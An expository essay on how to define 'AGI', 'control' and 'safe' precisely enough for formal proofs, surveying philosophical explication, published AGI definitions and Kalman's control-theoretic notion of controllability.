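# Defining AGI, Control and Safety Precisely Enough for Formal Arguments

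## What does a formal argument need from a definition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability, at about the human level or above it. Authors differ on how broad and how able it has to be, and on whether anyone could keep such a system safe. The debate about safety relies on three loosely used terms. "AGI" refers to the machines under discussion, "control" to what people, or devices working on their behalf, do to keep a machine's effects within chosen limits, and "safe" to the outcome they want. One researcher may use "control" to mean that a machine lets its operators switch it off, while another uses it to mean that somebody can correct the machine's side-effects anywhere in the outside world.

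Readers of a formal argument cannot ask what a term means, as they could in conversation. The writer defines every term and derives the conclusion from stated premises by explicit rules, so the conclusion holds for exactly the cases that the definitions cover.

Cryptographers have already made the word "secure" precise enough to use in proofs. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, the cryptographer Rogaway (2004) credits definitions with changing his field more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies did. A cryptographer now defines the problem, devises a protocol, and proves that the protocol meets the definition, assuming that some other scheme meets its own. It is much less clear whether "safe" can be made this precise, because people expect more of a safe machine than of a secure message.

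### A word that changes meaning halfway

Consider this argument:

1. An AGI that is not trying to kill us is safe.
2. Engineers can build an AGI that is not trying to kill us.
3. A safe AGI does not cause our deaths.
4. Therefore, engineers can build an AGI that does not cause our deaths.

Each premise sounds acceptable by itself, but "safe" describes the machine's aims in premise 1 and the consequences of running it in premise 3. If we call the first "safe-in-aim" and the second "safe-in-effect", the argument is no longer valid, because premises 1 and 2 show only that the machine is safe-in-aim, while premise 3 is about machines that are safe-in-effect. The argument would need another premise, that a machine which is not trying to kill us does not cause our deaths. That is an empirical claim, and it may well be false, since a machine that runs the world's factories could poison the air as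 a by-product that nobody monitors. A machine might also try to kill us and fail, which would make it safe-in-effect but not safe-in-aim.

Philosophers call this equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives a stock example: children should not work, everybody is somebody's child, so nobody should work. The mistake is obvious there, but it is easier to miss with "safe" because the two meanings are close and people who hope for one usually hope for the other too.

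Mathematical notation does not prevent an argument from using one word in two senses. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about how evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher Carnap traced this result to two senses of "confirm". In the absolute sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed threshold t (P(H | E) > t). In the incremental sense, E confirms H when it raises the probability of H (P(H | E) > P(H)). If the threshold is 0.9 and the evidence lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.95 to 0.92, the evidence confirms the hypothesis in the absolute sense but counts against it in the incremental sense. Some of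 Hempel's assumptions were about the absolute sense and others about the incremental sense, and the absurd result follows only when both kinds are combined.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

A word can be loose by being ambiguous, vague or general, and "child" is all three. It is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring or an offspring who has not grown up. In the second sense it is also vague, because it has borderline cases such as a sixteen-year-old, who is neither clearly a child nor clearly not one. It is general because it covers both girls and boys. Generality is easy to mistake for ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "uncle", which covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother under a single meaning.

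"Safe" has all three kinds of looseness. It is ambiguous under the test by contradiction, the best known of the tests for ambiguity in *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy*, because a speaker can truthfully call the factory machine both safe and not safe, using the word once about its aims and once about its effects. If we define "safe" as "does not cause our deaths", it is still vague, because no fact about the word settles how small the chance of our deaths must be. If we also set that number, the word is still general, because it covers both a machine that plays chess and a machine that runs a hospital.

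Ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. An author can remove an ambiguity by stating which ordinary meaning of the word is intended and keeping to it. This doesn't work for vagueness, because a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. The speaker can instead draw a line and admit to drawing it, and others will judge the line by how simple and useful it is and how much of ordinary usage it keeps. Generality needs no remedy. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases, and a theorem about all primes is worth having because the term is so general.

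More testing can settle some borderline cases but not others. If a boy is a borderline case of "obese" only because people are judging by eye, calculating his body mass index may settle the matter. Likewise, a laboratory that doesn't know whether its new model can do a chemist's job can find out by testing it. But if a model does most office work well and never manages to learn an unfamiliar trade, its developers might know everything about its abilities and still be unable to say whether it is an AGI, because the uncertainty is about what the term means.

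A proof that uses a vague word runs into the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next. By mathematical induction, a person 36,500 days old is a child. The same reasoning applies to a clear case of AGI that loses one trivial skill at a time. If no single loss stops it from being an AGI, then a pocket calculator is an AGI. In ordinary logic, rejecting the step from each case to the next means accepting that a single day or a single skill makes the difference somewhere. Logicians have ways of reasoning over all the acceptable places for the line at once, but more often they replace the vague word with an exact one before the proof begins.

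### Explication

Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, a term he introduced in 1945, and explained the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The loose concept is the explicandum, and the exact concept that replaces it is the explicatum. Brun (2015) describes the method's two steps in detail in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. The first is to settle informally which concept is at issue by separating the meanings of the word, choosing one, and collecting cases to which it clearly does or does not apply. The second is to give explicit rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory that will use it. An author therefore has to resolve a word's ambiguity before reducing its vagueness. If an author makes "safe" more precise without first choosing between aims and effects, it remains unclear which concept the new definition is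 meant to replace.

Carnap judged the result by four tests:

- **Similarity.** People must be able to use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter, though the two may disagree about some cases.
- **Exactness.** The rules for the new concept must be explicit enough to give it a place in a connected system of scientific concepts. Later writers have often taken this to mean an absence of vagueness.
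- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should figure in many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, in many theorems.
- **Simplicity.** Among candidates that do well on the other tests, the simplest wins.

A concept can pass each test to different degrees, and Carnap did not think that any loose concept has a single correct replacement. He allowed a replacement to reclassify even clear cases. People once counted whales as fish, and the biologists' replacement (roughly, "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate") excludes them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example, the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union required a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto failed to meet these requirements.

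Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, find a persistent tension between two of the tests, similarity and fruitfulness. A definition that stays close to the old concept inherits much of its imprecision, and one that moves away to reach strong theorems may no longer be about the same thing. Peter Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that to answer a philosophical question by replacing its concepts with scientific ones is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such questions arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so replacing them with clearer questions loses nothing of value. The reply is persuasive for some philosophical puzzles but weak for AI safety, because people who ask whether a machine will kill them are not confused by language, and a definition that leaves out their worry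 does not address the problem.

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that no method of control could keep AGI safe in the long run, makes three demands on the definitions in any rigorous argument about whether the control problem can be solved. The author must *pin down meanings*, which is Carnap's preliminary step, so that a word like "safe" does not refer to aims at one point in the argument and effects at another. The definition must be *comprehensive*, covering every aspect that bears on the problem, so a definition of safety cannot ignore lethal side effects that go unmonitored. It must also be *elegant*, leaving out whatever the problem does not yet require. Whether AGI would eventually kill everyone comes before the question of whether it would honour everyone's preferences, so a definition for the earlier question should not mention preferences. The last two demands conflict, since one adds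 conditions and the other removes them, and how to balance them depends on what the author wants to prove.

### Two errors

An exact definition can fail to match a concept by including cases the concept excludes or by leaving out cases it includes. For example, the physics definition of velocity includes the zero velocity of a parked car, although in everyday speech only moving things have velocity. The biological definition of fish leaves out whales, which the older concept included.

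Proposed definitions of AI terms are sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow. If "AGI" means a system that can pass a bar examination, it includes a program that can do nothing else. Requiring the system to do every job a human can do, including plumbing, would exclude one that could run every office but couldn't fix a pipe. Similarly, defining "safe" as "not trying to kill us" includes a machine that poisons us by accident, while "never harms anyone in any way" excludes an ordinary lift, since lifts sometimes injure people.

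Because the concepts have vague boundaries, a definition precise enough for a proof will nearly always include some cases it should exclude or exclude some it should include, and correcting one error tends to introduce the other. This is less of a problem for formal arguments than it seems, because a given proof can usually tolerate one of the two errors.

### The rule of direction

Which error a proof can tolerate depends on what it is meant to show. Consider all possible AI systems, each paired with the way people run it. Let A be the set of these pairs that fit the concept of AGI, and S the set that fit the concept of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Generalized Quantifiers* treats "some" as a relation that holds between two sets when they overlap. So "some AGI can be safe" means that A and S share a member, and "no AGI can be safe" means that they share none, or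 A ∩ S = ∅.

A proof uses sets that its author has defined, here called A\* and S\*. A lenient definition includes every case the concept covers and perhaps others, while a strict one includes only cases the concept covers.

Suppose an author wants to show that no AGI can be safe. The author defines both words leniently, so that A ⊆ A\* and S ⊆ S\*, and proves that A\* and S\* have no member in common. A system that was both an AGI and safe according to the concepts themselves would be in A and S, and therefore in A\* and S\*, which the proof rules out. So the result carries over from the definitions to the concepts.

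To prove that some AGI can be safe, an author needs to define both words strictly, so that A\* ⊆ A and S\* ⊆ S, and then exhibit one system that belongs to both A\* and S\*. That system also belongs to both A and S, which proves the claim.

A flawless proof can fail to support a claim if its definitions err in the wrong direction. Suppose a South African girl says that no elephant can be domesticated, then learns that Asia has another species of elephant. She should become less confident, because "elephant" covers animals she had never considered. Someone who proves that no AGI of one particular design can be safe, and then claims that no AGI can be safe, should also be less confident, because "AGI" covers designs that the proof does not address.

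*Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners* describes downward monotone functions, which reverse order, so a larger input gives a smaller output. "No AGI can be safe" is downward monotone in both the set of AGIs and the set of safe systems. Enlarging either set can turn the claim from true to false but never the reverse, so a proof that works for large sets also works for any smaller sets inside them. "Every AGI would be safe" is downward monotone only in the set of AGIs. Enlarging the set of safe systems makes that claim easier to satisfy, so its author must define "AGI" leniently and "safe" strictly.

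| Claim | In sets | Define "AGI" | Define "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI can be safe | A ∩ S = ∅ | leniently | leniently |
| Some AGI can be safe | A ∩ S ≠ ∅ | strictly | strictly |
| Every AGI would be safe | A ⊆ S | leniently | strictly |
| Some AGI could be unsafe | A ⊈ S | strictly | leniently |

The same rule applies to "control". If the claim is that nobody can control an AGI and thereby keep it safe, the definition of control must also be lenient. A proof that covers only off-switches doesn't rule out any other method of control.

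So far A and S have had sharp boundaries, but the real concepts are vague. A vague concept still has an inner edge, around the cases that clearly fall under it, and an outer edge, around everything it does not clearly exclude. On any acceptable reading, the boundary lies at or between these edges. Suppose that only eight systems are possible. Systems 6, 7 and 8 are clearly AGI, 4 and 5 are borderline, and 1, 2 and 3 are clearly not AGI. Systems 1 and 2 are clearly safe, 3 is borderline, and the rest are clearly unsafe. The inner edge of "AGI" encloses {6, 7, 8} and the outer edge {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. For "safe", the inner edge encloses {1, 2} and the outer edge {1, 2, 3}. "AGI" has four readings, since each of its two borderline systems can be included or left out, and "safe" has two, which makes eight combinations. The outer sets, {4, 5, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 2, 3}, have no member in common, so no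 AGI is safe on any of these combinations, and we can conclude this without deciding whether system 4 is an AGI.

If system 7 were clearly safe and nothing else changed, the inner sets would overlap, so some AGI would be safe on every reading. Again, the borderline cases would not affect the result.

The rule also explains why an elegant definition suits Ellen's purpose. Dropping a condition from "safe" makes the definition more lenient, which is what an impossibility proof needs. If no AGI can avoid killing everyone, then none can both avoid that and honour everyone's preferences. A proof that AGI can be safe needs a comprehensive definition instead, because a machine that leaves people alive but does nothing else for them may not be safe in any sense they would accept.

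A more lenient definition makes a proof cover more cases, any of which may be a counterexample. If "AGI" includes pocket calculators and "safe" includes anything that has never hurt anybody, the claim that no AGI can be safe is plainly false. Authors are therefore tempted to choose definitions that make their proof easy, and when both sides of a dispute do this, both can be right. The eight systems, as first described, show how this can happen if system 5 is a borderline case of "safe" as well as of "AGI". A pessimist with strict definitions proves that nothing in {6, 7, 8} is in {1, 2}. An optimist with lenient definitions points to system 5, which is in both outer sets. Both arguments are valid and they are consistent with each other, so the pessimist and the optimist disagree, if at all, about how to classify system 5.

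## How has AGI been defined, and which definitions can a proof use?

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies, which *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) identifies as the term's original use. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised the term with a simpler description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

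Researchers have tried to fill these gaps in four ways. Some score a machine mathematically over all possible environments, some compare it with humans, some measure how efficiently it learns, and some list properties it must combine. A proof can use the resulting definition only if arithmetic, a test or somebody's judgement settles the borderline cases, and if the definition's quantifier (the word, such as "most" or "every", that fixes how many tasks the machine must manage) supports the steps of the proof.

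### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
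- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one is right half the time.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
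- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer able to run any program that any other computer can run.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

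The result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a complexity of 2 bits and a market with a complexity of 4 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Agent A scores 1 in the maze and 0 in the market, for a weighted total of 0.25. Agent B scores 0.5 in the maze and 1 in the market, for a weighted total of 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875. A ranks as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average.

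On another reference machine, the shortest program for the maze might take 4 bits and the one for the market 2. A's total then falls to 0.0625 and B's rises to 0.03125 + 0.25 = 0.28125, which reverses the ranking. Changing the reference machine can change complexities only by a limited number of bits, because either machine can run a program that imitates the other. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a difference of a few bits, which hardly matters for a string a million bits long, can change the weights a great deal. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the order of agents can change, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine is simple.

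Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that without such a restriction the score can come out almost any way. They construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where an agent loses all future reward if it departs from a chosen behaviour. If that behaviour is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also take AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, and construct another machine on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they had no satisfactory account of what a natural one would be, and requiring the machine to be simple by the standards of another machine only moves the choice to that other machine.

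The weights are also disputed. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few below that level almost completely determine an agent's score.

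Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no algorithm calculates Kolmogorov complexity in every case. If one did, a short program could use it to search all bit strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. If that program is only a few thousand bits long, it is a description of the string in a few thousand bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million. Legg and Hutter accept that Υ can't be computed and call it a definition, not a practical test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully check either.

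A proof can use Υ even though it is uncomputable, because a mathematician can often show that one quantity is larger than another without calculating either. Legg and Hutter use this kind of argument to rank a simple program that learns from the results of its last action above one that acts at random. They also rank it above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does very well in one complex environment but badly in almost all others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* is more doubtful about general theorems, arguing that any theorem about Υ would either depend on the particular choices in the formula or be too weak to be interesting.

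Υ ranks agents but doesn't separate AGIs from other agents, which is a bigger difficulty for a proof about AGI. The natural threshold would be a human's score, but nobody knows it. Legg and Hutter speculate that it might not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. An author could pick a threshold between 0 and 1, which would in principle settle every borderline case, but they would still have to pick a reference machine. Requiring an agent to reach the threshold on at least one machine would count an agent that does nothing as an AGI, while requiring it on every machine would exclude all agents.

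A high score also guarantees little about an agent's particular abilities. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits contributes less than a millionth to the total, so an agent could fail in it completely and barely lower its score. A proof that relies on an AGI having a specific, complicated ability needs to assume that ability separately.

### Comparison with humans

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of this definition's focus on what a machine achieves, regardless of how it works, and its use of economic value as a possible yardstick. They object that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as making art, may have no well-defined economic value. A machine might also be able to do valuable work but never do it, for legal or social reasons.

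The word "most" is ambiguous unless we specify how to count work. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, nine worth $5 billion a year each and one worth $55 billion. A machine that outperforms humans at the nine less valuable kinds does most kinds of work, but they account for only 45% of the value. The Charter's wording does not settle whether this machine is an AGI. The machine can also change these values. If it makes translation nearly free, translation may stop being economically valuable work, and the machine's skill at it would then count for less.

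Even with the counting settled, "most" supports few inferences. A machine that outperforms humans at every kind of work must outperform them at designing computer chips, but outperforming them at most kinds implies nothing about chip design or any other particular kind. Adding a second majority can support a stronger conclusion. Suppose a machine outperforms humans at more than half of all kinds of work, and more than half of all kinds would each give it the means to do serious damage. Two majorities of the same collection must overlap, so the machine outperforms humans at some kind of work that would give it those means.

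"Most" also complicates the choice between strict and lenient definitions, because a longer list of tasks can make the definition easier or harder to meet, whereas with "every" it can only make it harder. A machine that can do six tasks out of ten passes. It fails if we add four tasks it cannot do (six out of fourteen), and passes again if we then add ten that it can (sixteen out of twenty-four). A reliable way to make the definition more lenient is to keep the list fixed and lower the required share.

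Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with levels of performance. An "Emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGIs reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The tasks include learning new skills, but the machine does not need a body. "Skilled adults" are those who have the skill in question, so a program that reads Latin badly ranks near the bottom, even though most adults cannot read Latin at all.

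The levels are nested because each sets only a minimum. If no Competent AGI can be safe, then no Expert, Exceptional or Superhuman AGI can be safe either. A proof that an AGI can be safe is strongest if it exhibits one at the highest level, because that system also meets the requirements of every lower level.

Deciding which level a given machine has reached is harder. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar chatbots Emerging overall, but Competent at short essays and simple coding. They called these ratings approximate and said that unambiguous ones would need a standard benchmark of tasks, which did not yet exist. Without one, the classification depends on the judgement of whoever makes it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the same framework as placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and below any level of genuine AGI. However, the framework's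 own table lists language models both as Competent narrow AI for a subset of tasks and as Emerging AGI overall.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a scale on which generality comes in degrees as well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they were dissatisfied that Morris and colleagues classed generality only as "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Five levels describe a machine more fully than two, but they have four boundaries instead of one, and each boundary can have borderline cases.

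In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI without the word "most", as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many different tests are correlated. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, specify tasks for each domain, and treat a total of 100% as AGI.

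| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

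GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now dated, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses them as its machine scores. It leaves out vision and hearing because neither fits the two human variables in its model.

People settle the borderline cases here too. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, partly so that companies cannot raise their scores by training on the answers. They let anyone grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different graders may arrive at different totals.

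The equal weights are another choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A machine could score 90% while having no long-term memory storage, which would amount to amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero in at least one domain.

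This dispute concerns how far a machine is from AGI and doesn't affect which machines count as AGI. With any positive weights and either kind of mean, the total reaches 100% only if the score in every domain does. A proof about machines that score 100% can therefore ignore the weights. If an author lowers the threshold to 90% so that an impossibility proof covers more machines, the weights matter again, because the amnesiac machine then counts as an AGI under equal weights.

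Because a score of 100% requires every task, a proof can take any task on the list as a premise. For instance, it can assume that an AGI can plan a sequence of actions or work out an unstated rule from feedback, but not that an AGI can design a better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call that "Recursive AI" and allow that it could arrive before or after AGI. Impossibility proofs often require much stronger abilities, and some include them in the definition of AGI, for example that an AGI matches humans on every problem instance with a provable answer, or that it can modify itself in any way that a program can.

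### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that a machine could do well on all these tasks without being intelligent, because its developers might have trained it on thousands of similar ones. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general capacity to reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks are from that experience.

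Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the faster learner would score higher on Chollet's measure. Like universal intelligence, Chollet's measure is a scale with no built-in threshold. Its mathematical version also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

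The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, publishes tests based on this idea. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of them.

An AI model plays such games through a harness, the software that connects it to the games, and its score can depend on which harness the tester chooses. Suppose a model solves 60% of the games with a plain harness and nearly all with one that keeps notes for the model and shows it the relevant ones at each move.

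The two scores differ because they belong to different systems, and definitions of AGI rarely make clear which kind of system they cover. Hendrycks and colleagues would be wary of the higher score, since they describe long contexts and external search as "contortions" that hide a model's lack of real memory. But someone worried about what a machine will do has less reason to care whether an ability comes from the model or from the software around it. A proof that no AGI can be safe should therefore allow a model any supporting software that engineers might add. A proof that some AGI can be safe has to specify the software and show that the model and software together are safe.

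Even a perfect score, with any harness, would not establish the premise a proof is likely to need. Efficiency is measured over a range of tasks, so a machine can be highly efficient overall and still be unable to learn some particular task. A much more useful premise would be that the machine can learn every task a human can learn, but no finite set of games can establish this. An author can stipulate it instead, and the proof then applies to whatever machines meet the condition, if there are any. Remmelt Ellen also bases his definition of AGI on learning, as self-sufficient learning machinery, but he also requires that it can keep itself going without people.

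### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees two problems with defining AGI as "human-level" AI. Humans differ so much in every kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level, and any AI that matched us in some respects would be far ahead in others and behind in the rest. He prefers to describe AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at tasks).

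Aguirre's "full" AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks, autonomously, at or beyond the level of top experts. No human can do that, so this definition is much stricter than Hendrycks and colleagues', which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Aguirre also defines weaker grades for general-purpose systems that perform at the level of an average person or perform most tasks at expert level, and he says all his categories are points on continuous scales.

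The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped to found, uses the same three properties in a proposal for regulation, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The proposal assigns an AI system to a risk tier by counting how many of the properties it has to a high degree. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has only intelligence, so it belongs in Tier 1. OpenAI's o3 model has generality and intelligence, so it belongs in Tier 2. A system with all three is an AGI and belongs in Tier 3, where its developer would have to prove mathematically that people can control it.

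The Institute explains each property with a short criterion and some examples. Strong autonomy, for instance, means performing many-step tasks or complex actions in the world "without significant human oversight or intervention", which includes self-driving cars but not GPT-4. The examples help classify similar cases, but they don't specify where the boundary lies. If an AI office assistant works alone all day but asks its manager to approve its three largest payments, somebody still has to decide whether that oversight is significant. Under the proposal, that decision would presumably fall to the national authorities that approve the systems.

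Tier 4 of the proposal covers any system that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or more than 10^20 a second in operation. The Institute would prohibit such systems until governments agree to lift the limit. A proof could use this condition as it stands, because counting operations settles nearly every case. But the condition describes AGI badly, since a narrow model could exceed the limit and an efficient AGI could stay below it. A theorem about Tier 4 would therefore apply to systems that use a lot of computation, whether or not they are AGI.

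The three-part definition is more useful in a proof than its vague terms suggest, because a system must have all three properties to qualify. Anything true of every highly autonomous system is therefore true of every AGI. A proof that no highly autonomous system can be safe would also show that no AGI can be safe, without having to define what counts as general. But self-driving cars are highly autonomous by the Institute's criterion, and it is hard to believe that none can ever be safe. Such a proof would probably have to use generality or intelligence as well, and then specify how much of it a system needs.

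### A definition settled by judgement

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, included terms about AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft could lose part of its rights to OpenAI's models and products, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). The companies reportedly considered a financial definition of AGI as an AI that generates $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sum as profit and Aguirre describes it as revenue, and the two could differ greatly for a company with high costs.

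A sum of money is an exact criterion once the accounting is clear. It fails Carnap's test of similarity, though, because a product can be very profitable without being an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which has generated billions of dollars.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A panel can consider things that nobody thought to write down, and its verdict would have been enough for the contract, which only required a decision about one machine at one time. But a proof about all AGIs also covers machines that nobody has built yet. It can't use "whatever the panel would accept" as its definition, because that doesn't specify anything those machines can do.

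The panel lost this role in April 2026, when the companies removed the AGI clause. Exame reports that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances, so the licence term depends on a date instead of a vague event.

### Objections to the term

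In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should rely less on the term because a goal this contested makes it harder to choose good research goals. People who say they are working towards AGI appear to agree but may want quite different things. The definitions collected in the paper range from a flexible intelligence about as reliable as a human's to one that surpasses the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Talk of generality also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, and a goal that sounds purely technical can conceal a choice about whose needs matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

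Two years earlier, Morris and colleagues had argued for keeping the term AGI and making it measurable rather than leaving it vague, because people use it to state goals, make predictions and identify risks. Their levels also accommodate rival definitions. Some writers claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs, which fits the Emerging level, while the Charter's definition is closer to Exceptional. Aguirre calls such labels reductive but also keeps them, because they correspond to thresholds in AI's effects on society.

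These replies address the complaint about false agreement better than the complaint about values. If one laboratory says "Competent AGI" and another says "Exceptional AGI", they can at least see that they mean different things. But the levels give no reason to build either, and a researcher who wants an AI that detects cancer may be better off pursuing that goal directly.

A proof can use an exact condition in place of the term "AGI" throughout, so its writer does not have to decide whether AGI is a good goal. But readers can still appear to agree when they do not, if they apply the conclusion to AGI in their own sense. For example, a theorem about machines that score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks does not cover a machine with no long-term memory, even if that machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and therefore counts as an AGI under OpenAI's Charter.

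## What does it mean to control an AI?

Engineers had an exact definition of control decades before anyone tried to define AGI. It comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, and includes a test that needs only arithmetic. Researchers have since written looser definitions for AI, partly because they also try to capture why people want control.

### Moving a system to any state

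In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman called a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The simplest case is a linear system, whose state is a list of n numbers, x, that changes at each step by the rule

next x = Ax + Bu

The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, u is the input, and B determines which of the state's numbers the input directly changes. To test the system, we place B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side to form one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent.

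Suppose the state has two variables, with A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Without any input, the first variable keeps its value and the second doubles at every step. The input changes only the first. AB is (1 × 1, 2 × 0) = (1, 0), the same as B, so the matrix has rank 1 and the system fails the test. If the second variable starts at 1, it will be 1,024 after ten steps, whatever the input.

If B is (1, 1), the input reaches both variables. AB is then (1, 2), so the rank is 2, and one input can steer both variables because they respond to it differently over time. To get from (0, 0) to (3, 5), the operator enters 2 and then 1, which takes the system to (2, 2) and then (3, 5).

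The operator cannot keep the system there, though, because the first variable stays at 3 only if the next input is 0, and the second stays at 5 only if that input is −5. Kalman's definition is about reaching a state, but people who worry about AI usually want a machine to stay within limits. For that they need what control theorists call a robust invariant set, a set of states within which a controller can keep the system despite any permitted disturbance.

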